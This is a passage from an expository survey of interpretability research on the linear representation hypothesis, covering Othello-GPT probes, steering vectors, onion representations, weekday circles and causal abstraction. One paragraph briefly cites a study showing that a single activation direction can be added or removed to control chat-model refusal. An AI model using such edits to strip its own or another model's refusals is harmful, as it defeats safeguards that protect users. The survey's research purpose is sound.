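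The distribution D matters as much as the feature. If D contained only positions where it is black's turn, colour would pass the test. In an older example given by Lee and colleagues, adding and subtracting GloVe word vectors solved 75 percent of one set of analogies like "king is to queen as man is to woman", but fewer than 30 percent of a larger set.

This precision means that each result covers very little. A linear representation of sentiment in one model is not evidence that the same model, or any other, represents honesty linearly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet explain why a given feature is linear in some of these combinations and not in others.

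### Probes and steering vectors

Editing a feature, rather than only reading it, involves another assumption. Researchers add a steering vector to an activation to change what the network does. A computer stores this vector as a list of numbers of the same length as a linear probe's weights, and researchers often use one as the other. Yao and colleagues argue that they are different mathematical objects because they respond differently to a change of coordinates.

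Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, the ownership m of a disc and the turn t, each +1 or −1. The probe that reads ownership has the weights (1, 0). Giving one of the opponent's discs to the player about to move means raising m from −1 to +1, so the steering vector is (2, 0), which points in the same direction as the probe's weights.

Suppose we now change coordinates by multiplying every activation by the 2×2 matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which turns (m, t) into (m + t, t). The steering vector is still (2, 0), since raising m by 2 raises m + t by 2 and leaves t unchanged. The probe's weights become (1, −1), because (m + t) − t = m. The steering vector and the probe's weight vector are now 45 degrees apart, although the network and the feature are the same.

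A researcher who knew only the new coordinates might add the probe's weights (1, −1) to the activation. In the old coordinates, this adds (2, −1). It changes the disc's owner as intended, but also lowers t by 1, which damages the network's record of whose turn it is. In general, changing coordinates by A turns a steering vector v into Av and a probe's weights w into (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probes into non-zero steering vectors gives consistent results under every invertible A.

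A rule does exist if fewer changes of coordinates count as harmless, so Yao and colleagues ask researchers to state which changes leave their claim unchanged.

| Changes that leave the claim the same | What the claim can be about |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | Whether a linear probe with a constant can read a feature; whether pairs differ by the same vector; the dimension of a subspace |
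| Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, plus a shift | Also angles between directions |
| Rotations and reflections, plus a shift | Also lengths, distances and the size of an edit |

If rotations and reflections are the only changes of coordinates that make no difference, a probe's weights can also be used as a steering vector. If uniform scaling makes no difference either, the weights still give the direction of the edit but not its size.

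Yao and colleagues use a study by Arditi and colleagues of how chat models refuse requests as an example. Arditi and colleagues computed one vector, then either added it to activations, where its length matters, or removed their component along its line, where its length makes no difference. Both edits worked, and the study cites both as evidence that a single direction controls refusal. Yao and colleagues don't dispute the experiments, but they think the combined conclusion is stronger than either edit supports.

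The network's design also limits the choice. An attention head weights each position using the dot product of two lists of numbers, a query and a key. In the basic design, applying any invertible matrix to the queries and a matching one to the keys changes no predictions. The angle between two keys therefore depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights training produced. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* notes a similar freedom at the last layer, where a change of coordinates leaves all output probabilities the same.

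The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes an "all-or-none" theorem that, under specific conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them.

For Othello-GPT, the claim that a linear probe can read ownership belongs in the first row of the table. Nanda and colleagues also edited the board by adding the probe's own direction. This relied on the network's original coordinates being suitable for turning one object into the other, which wasn't guaranteed, so the success of the edits is a further finding that doesn't follow from the probe's accuracy alone.

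Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) draw a related distinction in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They call a set of features linearly represented if the activation is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the value of its feature, and linearly accessible if a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates can recover each value. In the new coordinates of the example, the vector for m is (1, 0) and the vector for t is (1, 1). These are not at right angles, but the probe (1, −1) recovers m exactly because it is at right angles to the vector for t. Features can also be linearly represented without being linearly accessible.

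### Whether a failed probe can count against the hypothesis

The main objection to the hypothesis is that nothing could refute it. It runs as follows:

1. According to the hypothesis, networks represent features as directions, but it doesn't specify which properties are features.
2. When a linear probe for some property fails, a defender can reply that the property was the wrong one, and that the network represents something related to it linearly.
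3. There is always another property to suggest.
4. So no failed probe, and no number of them, counts against the hypothesis.
5. A claim that no observation could count against is not a scientific hypothesis.

Lee and colleagues raise this objection to the weak version, whose defenders can always answer "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!" The strong version faces the same problem unless there is an independent way to tell which features a network uses. On this view, the change from black and white to mine and theirs looks like the same kind of reply.

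A defender can reply that the outcome was uncertain beforehand. Nanda reports that Chris Olah and Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of Li and colleagues' paper, discussed the question independently of his project. As Nanda understands it, Olah predicted on record that the two-layer probe was computing its answer from an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the network's representation was non-linear. Wattenberg had good reason, since the edits through the two-layer probe had worked. Nanda leaned towards a linear representation of simpler features but took the edits as moderate evidence against it.

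The new labels also passed tests that weren't used to choose them, any of which they could have failed. Edits along the new directions changed the predicted moves correctly, individual neurons could be interpreted as detectors of "mine" and "theirs", and Hazineh and colleagues found the same contrast in networks they trained themselves.

This reply answers the charge that Nanda merely rescued the hypothesis after the fact. But Olah's prediction, as Nanda reports it, was only that some unnamed linear variable existed. If Nanda had searched for months without success, Olah could still have been right about a variable that nobody had thought of. A search can therefore confirm such a prediction but not refute it, so premises 2 and 3 still hold for the general hypothesis. Tests could, however, have refuted the specific claim that followed, which was that this network represents ownership linearly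 and uses that representation to choose moves.

A relabelling is empty if it implies nothing beyond the probe's own output. A researcher could rescue any failed probe by redefining the feature as whatever the probe outputs. The probe would then be perfectly accurate, but the new definition would not imply which moves become legal after an edit. "Mine" and "theirs", by contrast, have a meaning in the rules of the game, apply to all 64 squares in the same way and imply a particular set of legal moves.

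Lee and colleagues discuss a study that checked whether linear decoders could use an image network's activations to predict properties such as an object's size better than chance. Such a statistical test can show that the activations are related to the property, but it can't establish that the network as a whole is organised by directions.

The general hypothesis is therefore better understood as a search strategy. When a linear probe fails on something a network seems to represent, researchers can look for a related variable that the network represents linearly. This strategy has had one striking success, in Othello-GPT. Its usefulness depends on how often such searches succeed, and we can't tell that from the published cases.

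### A relabelling that failed

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) carried out such a search and reported each step in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read input one token at a time and keep a single list of numbers, the hidden state, as memory. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them. They succeeded 95 to 100 percent of the time, so they must store which token was in which position, and a defender of the linear representation hypothesis can't easily dismiss this as a property the network doesn't use.

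Csordás and colleagues first tested the hypothesis that the hidden state has a separate subspace for each position (a subspace is the set of points reachable by moving along a few directions, such as a plane). They trained a rotation of the hidden state and a rule assigning each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then copied the coordinates for some positions from one run into another and checked whether the network repeated the correct mixture of the two sequences.

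This worked only in the larger networks, so they changed the labels. They then hypothesised that the networks store pairs of neighbouring tokens, again in separate subspaces. The table shows what percentage of the time the edited networks produced the right sequence, for hidden states of different lengths.

| Hypothesis | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
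| A subspace for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| A scale for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The new labels raised the score from 18 to 97 percent at 256 numbers, an improvement much like the one in Othello, but made no difference at 48 and 64 numbers. The method can work at these smaller sizes, since it succeeded on small networks with a different design.

Csordás and colleagues found the third hypothesis by looking at the gates, which control how much of each new token enters the hidden state. In the small networks, all the gates gradually close together, so each token enters at a smaller scale than the one before. The network stores every token along the same directions, and only the size of a token's contribution shows its position. They call this an onion representation, because one has to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

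An onion with two tokens fits in a single number. Let each token be +1 or −1, and store the first plus a tenth of the second. The four possible values are:

| First token | Second token | Stored number |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.9 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 |

The sign of the stored number gives the first token. The second token is +1 when the stored number is 1.1 or −0.9, and −1 when it is 0.9 or −1.1, so no single threshold separates the two cases. To read the second token, one has to work out the first and subtract it from the stored number.

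For the small GRUs, this refutes the strong version of the hypothesis, which requires a separate direction or subspace for every feature the network uses, but it doesn't refute every version. In the example, adding 0.2 changes the second token from −1 to +1 whatever the first token is, so the intervention version holds even though the measurement version fails. Csordás and colleagues also made their successful edits by adding a vector, the difference between two tokens' vectors, scaled for the position. In Garg and colleagues' terms, an ideal onion is linearly represented but not linearly accessible.

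In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) identify a related problem with order. In their formulation of the hypothesis, an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. If the concepts are the numbers 2, 1 and 7, the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same sum, so the network couldn't distinguish them. Treating "7 in third place" as a separate concept solves this, but it multiplies the number of concepts and leaves the vectors for "7 in second place" and "7 in third place" unrelated.

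Their alternative is to give each item and each position its own vector, multiply every number in one by every number in the other, and add up the results for the whole sequence. A linear probe can recover the item at any position as long as no position's vector is a weighted sum of the others. The onion representation does not meet this condition because its positions differ only in scale. When Zhang and McCoy replaced the hidden states with approximations of this form in recurrent networks trained to copy or reverse six tokens, the networks still gave the right output 99.97 percent of the time. In large language models reading simple sentences, the approximation accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation in the activations but left much of it unexplained.

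### Circles, spokes and the days of the week

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, question another of the hypothesis's assumptions, that each feature has only one dimension. They call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently, because each could be a separate feature. The position of a point moving around a circle is irreducible, because its horizontal coordinate always carries information about its vertical one.

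They searched for such features by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found planes in which the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, and other planes in which the months do. To test whether models use these circles, they gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125.

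They then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, about as many as guessing would, so a circle can exist without helping the model with this task.

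The circles refute the strong version if it requires each feature to have a single direction, but not a version that allows a feature a plane or another small subspace. Engels and colleagues call their features "linear" in this wider sense. What a linear probe can read from the circle also depends on the labels. Seven days around a circle are the corners of a heptagon, and a straight line can separate any one corner from the other six, so a linear probe can name the day. But if the label is the day's number from 0 to 6, no weighted sum of the two coordinates gives it, for the same reason that none gives a digit's value on Levy and Geva's circles.

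More recent work questions whether the days form a meaningful circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

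Gupta and colleagues also moved activations halfway towards the next day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. The model seems to represent the time of day along a separate direction, much as the original hypothesis suggests.

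When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps, the later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days. Prompts that were ambiguous between two days produced activations that stayed in line with one of the days but moved closer to the centre, rather than falling halfway between the two on the circle. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states, which they compare to spokes. On this account, the days are more like ordinary directions, with distance from the centre reflecting certainty, although seven directions in one plane can't vary independently. Weekdays are a favourable case for this conclusion because there are only seven of them, and the paper leaves continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

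### Rare facts

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. They asked whether a single matrix W and constant b can turn the activation s for the subject ("France"), taken from a middle layer, into the final activation o from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"):

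o ≈ W·s + b

They estimated W and b for each relation from the model's behaviour on eight examples. They then tested these estimates by using them to edit one subject's activation so that the model would give another subject's answer. The success rate of these edits correlated strongly (0.82) with how often the subjects and objects of a relation appeared together in the training data. The success rate was consistently above 90 percent once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. It made no difference when in training a model reached this number.

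Lee and colleagues list the rare relations among the cases where researchers found no linear representation. These relations are counterexamples to a strong version of the hypothesis that covers relations, since one matrix doesn't work for all of them. They are weaker evidence about how models store rare facts, because the test covers the whole computation from subject to answer and can fail even if a linear probe could read both the subject and the answer. Models also tend to recall rare facts less well, so in some cases there may be little to find. Merullo and colleagues note that it was unclear whether common concepts are more often linear or just easier to identify with current methods.

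### How many features fit

A network that gave each feature a direction at right angles to all the others could store only as many features as there are numbers in its activations. A language model presumably needs far more. The usual answer is superposition, the idea that directions can overlap slightly as long as only a few features are active at once. Garg and colleagues worked out how many features a network can store this way.

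Suppose there are m possible features with values between −1 and 1, at most k of them are active for any input, and a linear probe must recover each value with an error below ε. For a fixed ε, a number of activation dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough. This is close to the minimum, which grows at least as fast as (k² / log k) · log(m/k). If the probes may be non-linear, a number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough.

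The proof that so few dimensions suffice uses random directions. A probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature, in proportion to the overlap between their directions. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features together add an error of less than ε. Random directions in d dimensions can meet this condition when d is about

4k² ln(m) / ε²

With a million features, ten active at once and an error below 0.5, this gives about 22,000 dimensions. A billion features would need about 33,000, only 50% more dimensions for a thousand times as many features. Keeping a million features but doubling the number active at once to 20 would quadruple the dimensions to about 88,000. These numbers are guaranteed to be enough even in the worst case, and a real network might need fewer.

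The result removes one reason for doubting the strong version, that a network wouldn't have enough directions for all its features. But Garg and colleagues assume linear representation and calculate what follows, so the result isn't evidence that networks work this way. It also shows that when many features are active at once, a network short of space could store more of them if they didn't have to be linearly readable. This may explain why, among the GRUs, only the smallest relied on the onion representation alone, though Csordás and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

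The next layer also can't use all the stored features at once. Each of its neurons takes one weighted sum, so a layer with a few thousand neurons can't pick out a million features individually. Garg and colleagues suggest that each layer must therefore do more than extract single features.

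## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A network uses a piece of information if its output causally depends on it. A probe can't establish this, so researchers edit the activations, as Li and colleagues did with the discs in Othello-GPT, and check whether the output changes to match. But to choose what to edit, a researcher has to describe the network's contents in some set of variables, and a successful edit isn't obviously evidence for those variables over others.

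### Swapping part of one run into another

A common type of intervention compares the network with an algorithm it might be following. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm first works out whether the first pair matches (B₁), then whether the second does (B₂), and answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree.

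Here is a small network for this task, adapted from one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand. It receives four numbers, each 0 or 1, and computes

p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), q = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), r = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), s = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If the first pair matches, p and q are both 0. If it differs, one of them is 1. The later layers compute d₁ = p + q and d₂ = r + s, and then

y = |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂)

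The network answers "no" if y is above 0 and "yes" otherwise. To test the claim that p and q together hold B₁, a researcher carries out an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second differs, so y = 0.01 and the answer is "no".
2. Run it on a source input, such as 1, 0, 0, 0, and record p = 1 and q = 0.
3. Run the base input again, but replace p and q with the recorded values. Now d₁ and d₂ are both 1, so y = −1.98 and the answer is "yes".
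4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. B₁ comes from the source ("differs") and B₂ from the base ("differs"). They agree, so the algorithm also answers "yes".

The network passes this trial. Its interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials it passes over many pairs of inputs:

accuracy = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer / all swaps tested

The accuracy for this network is 100 percent. It is lower for a false claim, such as that p and q hold the first object, x₁. In the trial above, x₁ is 1 in both inputs, so an algorithm based on this claim would still answer "no" after the swap, while the network answers "yes". Over all possible pairs of inputs, the false claim's accuracy is 50 percent, no better than guessing.

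If a network and an algorithm agree under all such swaps, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own separate neurons, so researchers usually apply an alignment map first. The map rewrites the activation in new coordinates, the researcher swaps some of them, and the inverse map converts the result back. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger helped develop, trains the map so that as many swaps as possible succeed. In the original version, the map could only rotate or reflect the space.

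### Othello edits and the two labellings

In Othello-GPT, edits guided by "black" and "white" worked about as well as edits guided by "mine" and "theirs". An example with one square shows why. Suppose C0 is empty, D1 holds a white disc, E2 holds a black one, and black is about to move. C0 is then a legal move. For the disc on D1, the colour c is −1, the turn t is +1 and the ownership m is −1 ("theirs").

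One researcher wants D1 to be black, so c should become +1, and another wants it to be "mine", so m should become +1. Because m = c·t and the turn t stays the same, each change implies the other. Both researchers therefore intend the same edited board and expect C0 to become illegal along this diagonal. If the network responds correctly, both researchers' tests succeed.

Nanda and colleagues added the same vector whoever was about to move, which makes a white disc black on black's turns and a black disc white on white's turns. Li and colleagues calculated new steps for each activation, so their method could push in opposite directions on the two players' turns. As long as the test positions include both players' turns, the success of a fixed vector is some evidence that the model uses ownership.

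A more direct test would change the turn signal and leave the rest of the activation alone. The two accounts then predict different moves.

| What the later layers read | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership: D1 is theirs, E2 is mine | C0 is legal | C0 is still legal |
| Colour and turn: D1 is white, E2 is black, black to move | C0 is legal | C0 is illegal along this diagonal |

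The edit would have to come after the layers that compute ownership. If it came earlier, the network could compute ownership from the wrong turn, and both accounts would predict a change. Nanda and colleagues report no such edit.

An interchange intervention could also distinguish between the accounts if the base and source inputs had different players to move. Suppose black is to move in the base, with black discs on D1 and E2, so C0 is illegal along the diagonal. In the source, white is to move and D1 also holds a black disc. If the swapped part represents colour, nothing changes, because D1 is black in both inputs. If it represents ownership, D1 changes from "mine" to "theirs" and C0 becomes legal.

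### Any algorithm can fit any network

Both tests assume the researcher knows which part of the activation to change. Suppose the activation holds m and t as two separate numbers, and the researcher uses an alignment map that converts (m, t) to (m·t, t). Since m·t = c, the new coordinates are colour and turn. The map is invertible for these values because multiplying m·t by t gives back m.

Changing only the turn now means flipping t while keeping c fixed. The map translates this back into a flip of both t and m, so the network predicts white's moves, as the colour account requires. Swapping colour between two runs also gives the result that account predicts. Colour passes both tests, even though the network stores ownership. A linear map couldn't produce this result, because no weighted sum of m and t equals m·t. So whether interventions can distinguish the two labellings depends on which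 alignment maps the researcher allows.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how much freedom unrestricted maps give. If the alignment map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and digital images.
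2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activation. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet this condition, if one ignores the rounding of numbers in a computer.
3. From every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer without a tie.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order of layers, to give each of the algorithm's variables one of its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
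5. The network gives the right answer to every input when nobody intervenes.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Since the inputs are countable, each can have a serial number, and by the second assumption each activation in an ordinary run comes from only one input. The map can therefore put a version of the serial number into every coordinate. In a layer with three coordinates, input 7 becomes (7, 7, 7) and input 12 becomes (12, 12, 12). Any single coordinate then identifies the input, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm. The researcher can declare that the first coordinate holds B₁.

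A swap from input 12 into input 7 produces (12, 7, 7). This combination never occurs in an ordinary run, so the researcher can still choose which activation the map translates it into. The researcher works out the algorithm's answer after the swap and picks an activation from which the remaining layers give that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists, and there are uncountably many because slightly different activations lead to the same answer. Only countably many are already in use, so an unused one is always available and the map stays invertible. Every swap then succeeds because the right answers are built into the map, and the network does little more than supply distinct activations.

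### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find them. They first used a three-layer network trained on the task of comparing two pairs, with each object described by four numbers. With linear maps, accuracy for B₁ and B₂ was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the variables were harder to find there. Accuracy was close to perfect in every layer when the maps were non-linear. Even on networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80 percent accuracy.

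They also studied Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences that introduce two people and then have one give something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text ends "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100 percent accuracy. The maps also matched it, though less accurately, to trained models with 31 and 70 million weights, even though those models never learned the task.

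The model with 410 million weights began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A complex non-linear map scored nearly 100 percent throughout training, even before the model had learned anything, so its score can't show when the model acquired the ability. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues admit that this makes the linear map look more trustworthy, but they could not formalize this intuition. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also have learned part of the task.

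The non-linear map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. It had apparently learned what to do with particular names instead of finding a general variable. Testing on new names is a practical way to detect a map that computes the answer itself, but not a complete solution, because the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names. Powerful probes present much the same problem.

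### Which maps to admit

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who challenged loose definitions of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. They also discuss a circuit for the task of comparing two pairs that computes B₁ and the final answer without computing B₂. A researcher can still recover B₂ by checking whether B₁ and the final answer agree, just as one can recover colour from ownership and turn. But to change B₁ while keeping B₂ the same, an intervention has to alter two parts of the circuit at once.

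Geiger and colleagues prefer to say that this circuit follows the original algorithm in a minimal sense, because the algorithm correctly predicts what each intervention will do. Many people would say that it doesn't really follow the algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues add that a true claim of this kind may explain very little. A good explanation should also predict how the network will respond to new inputs, and perhaps how it will change with further training. An algorithm is more likely to do this if the map picks out variables in a form that the network uses. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used variables found with linear maps to help predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task.

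This reply replaces a fixed rule about maps with a test. For Othello, one could fit one map for colour and another for ownership on some positions, then compare how well they predict the effect of swaps on very different positions. The reply leaves open whether the maps should be linear, and Geiger and colleagues expect the answer to vary between kinds of system and task. They also say that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding the required maps, even with several layers of reversible networks. That is true for an algorithm that copies the first object, which stayed at about 50 percent, but not for most of the other algorithms.

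In a version of the same paper that cites work from 2026, Geiger and colleagues remark that there is no known case of a pretrained language model that holds a causal variable non-linearly. The best-known exceptions to linearity don't contradict this. The onion representations of Csordás and colleagues occur in small recurrent networks, and the circles for days and digits lie in planes, which a linear map can isolate. OLMo 2 32B may be an exception, because probes could not read its numbers well, but it is unclear how the model stores them. The remark therefore still seems to be true, but it is weak evidence that no such variables exist, because most searches for causal variables in language models have used linear maps, which would have missed them.

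### Edits that work by another route

According to Sutter and colleagues' summary of the dispute, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that even a linear swap, made along a chosen direction, can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without controlling the feature the researcher had in mind.

An example with three numbers shows how this can happen. Let u and w both record a feature as +1 or −1, and let v always be 0 in ordinary runs. The network's answer is the sign of w + 2v, so it does not depend on u. The base input has u = −1, v = 0 and w = −1, and the source input has u = +1, v = 0 and w = +1. A researcher replaces only the base's component of (u, v) along the direction (1, 1) with the source's. This adds 1 to both numbers, so u becomes 0 and v becomes 1. Since w is still −1, the network now computes −1 + 2 = +1, and its answer changes as if the feature had changed.

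In ordinary runs, neither u nor v affects the answer. The swap worked because the direction combines u, which tracks the feature but has no effect, with v, which can affect the answer but always stays at 0. Swapping both numbers would set u to +1 and leave v at 0, so the answer would stay the same. When a swap along one direction changes the answer but a swap of the larger space containing it does not, this kind of illusion is a likely cause.

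In a reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating edits, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. In the example, the direction does give the researcher control over the answer, so there is no illusion if causality means only that changing one thing changes another. But someone who wants to know how the network normally reaches its answer would draw the wrong conclusion. The risk is greatest when researchers search for a direction by checking which swaps change the output, as distributed alignment search does. Nanda and colleagues instead took their Othello directions from probes trained only to read the board.

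### Readable boards that resist editing

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona compared reading and editing more systematically in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (October 2026). They trained transformers of the same size on several simulated worlds. Some were versions of Othello, which they labelled with "mine", "theirs" and "empty". In the others, two discs moved at constant speed, and the network's only input was a row of rays, each giving the brightness of the nearest disc it hit.

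They tried three kinds of edit. The linear edit makes the smallest change that moves a linear probe's reading to the target. The gradient edit uses a two-layer probe, much like the edit Li and colleagues used. The third replaces the whole activation at one layer with the output of an inverse map, a small network trained to predict the activation from the state of the world. None of these methods was trained on the outputs the edits should produce.

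To score an edit, let e be the distance between the network's prediction and the correct output for the edited world, and u the distance to the correct output for the original world. Both cover only the parts of the output that should change. The edit index is

(u − e) / (u + e)

The index runs from −1, where the prediction still matches the original world, to +1, where it matches the edited one. An edit counts as successful if the index is at least +0.4 and the error over the whole output falls by at least a quarter. In the table, a probe score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a constant guess.

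| World and labels | Linear probe | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Othello | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Moves next to one's own discs, with captures | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Moves next to one's own discs, no captures | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Ordinary moves, no captures | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Moving discs, 5 rays, positions and velocities | 0.85 | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |
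| Moving discs, 5 rays, groups of positions | 0.93 | +0.51 | +0.60 | +0.91 |

The probes were nearly as good or better on the simplified versions of Othello, but the edits worked less well. In the version with ordinary moves but no captures, every game fills the board with the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's square determines its colour. Probes recovered the board perfectly even from an untrained network. The trained network can predict legal moves without a separate record of colour, and no edit changed its predictions as intended.

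The version with neighbouring moves and no captures is harder to interpret, because legal moves there do depend on who owns which discs. An inverse map trained only on positions after one move number succeeded, with an index of +0.86. It also worked at nearby moves when the same player was about to move, but failed when the other player was. Perhaps this network records colour, which would make the relative labels that work well for ordinary Othello the wrong ones here. But linear edits based on a probe trained at that single move number still failed, which a simple colour direction would not explain. Testing this version with black and white labels would help show whether the network records colour.

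The last two rows of the table come from the same network with different labels. Edits guided by probes failed when Brodjian and colleagues described each disc by its position and velocity, but both kinds of edit succeeded when they grouped together the positions that look the same through the rays. Changing the labels can therefore reverse the result of a causal test as well as that of a probe. Part of the improvement may come from having fewer, coarser categories. With 8 rays, evenly spaced groups that ignored the rays also helped, though less than groups based on them.

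The inverse map succeeded even with positions and velocities, but this doesn't show that the network represents them. Brodjian and colleagues found that the middle layers already contain a rough version of the next frame, which later layers refine. The inverse map works by writing this partial frame into the network. Someone who saw only the successful edits might conclude that the network tracks the discs in two-dimensional space.

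They explain this by arguing that training only pushes a network to keep what prediction requires. To test this, they showed each frame from a different viewpoint and made the network fix its internal state before it received the next viewpoint, so the state had to be useful from any angle. With 8 rays, the index for positions and velocities rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for linear edits and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient edits. The gain disappeared when the network could access earlier frames after receiving the viewpoint. All of these edits concern only the next prediction, and every network had the same design, so the results may differ for later predictions or other designs.

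In ordinary Othello, Brodjian and colleagues needed only one linear edit, which worked when made after the fourth or fifth layer but failed from the sixth layer onwards. Nanda and colleagues had needed to edit several layers of their network. The single edit may have worked because it calculates the required change for each position instead of always adding the same vector. A failed edit at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use a variable.

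### A board made of local rules

Successful edits show that Othello-GPT's predictions depend on its record of the board, but they don't show that it follows the short procedure a programmer would write. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin et al., 2024) suggests that it relies on many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one neuron in an early layer roughly follows this rule: if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is wrong when the disc on B4 or C4 was not the opponent's to capture. Later layers correct the error, so the network takes longer to reach the right board in those cases.

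A comment on the post suggests why a transformer might work this way. Working out which discs a move captures requires knowing the board before that move. The network computes earlier boards, but finishes each one only in its middle layers. By the time it can use a finished earlier board at the current position, too few layers remain to work out the current board. The early layers therefore have only partial information, and rules that are usually right are one way to use it.

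Other neurons translate the board into legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns in which a line of discs makes a particular move legal. Lin and colleagues found neurons in three of the later layers that detect about 75 percent of these patterns almost perfectly. In most of the later layers, switching off a pattern neuron lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 percent on average. In the last layer, it raised the probability by 15 percent, so the neurons there seem to lower the probability of moves, perhaps to even out the probabilities of the legal ones. Lin and colleagues call this an interim report and do not rule out that the network also has a compact algorithm.

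*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extended this work with decision trees, which predict a neuron's activation through a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees' predictions, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

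The researchers also switched off only the neurons for one pattern. A move's probability fell by 0.057 on average where that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore contribute to the patterns that their trees describe, but the difference is modest, and the network must have other ways to recognise legal moves. The researchers also cite work by Maar on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not follow local rules.

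Board edits can't determine how much of the network works by local rules. Both a compact algorithm and a large collection of pattern neurons would take the ownership of each square as input, so changing D1 from "theirs" to "mine" would make C0 illegal in either case.

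## What "the model represents X" can mean

Edits to Othello-GPT show that its predictions depend on its record of the board, but not how to describe that record. One possible description is "Othello-GPT represents that D4 is black". D4 is one of the four centre squares, so it always holds a disc, and only the colour is in question. Whether the description is true depends on what "represents" requires.

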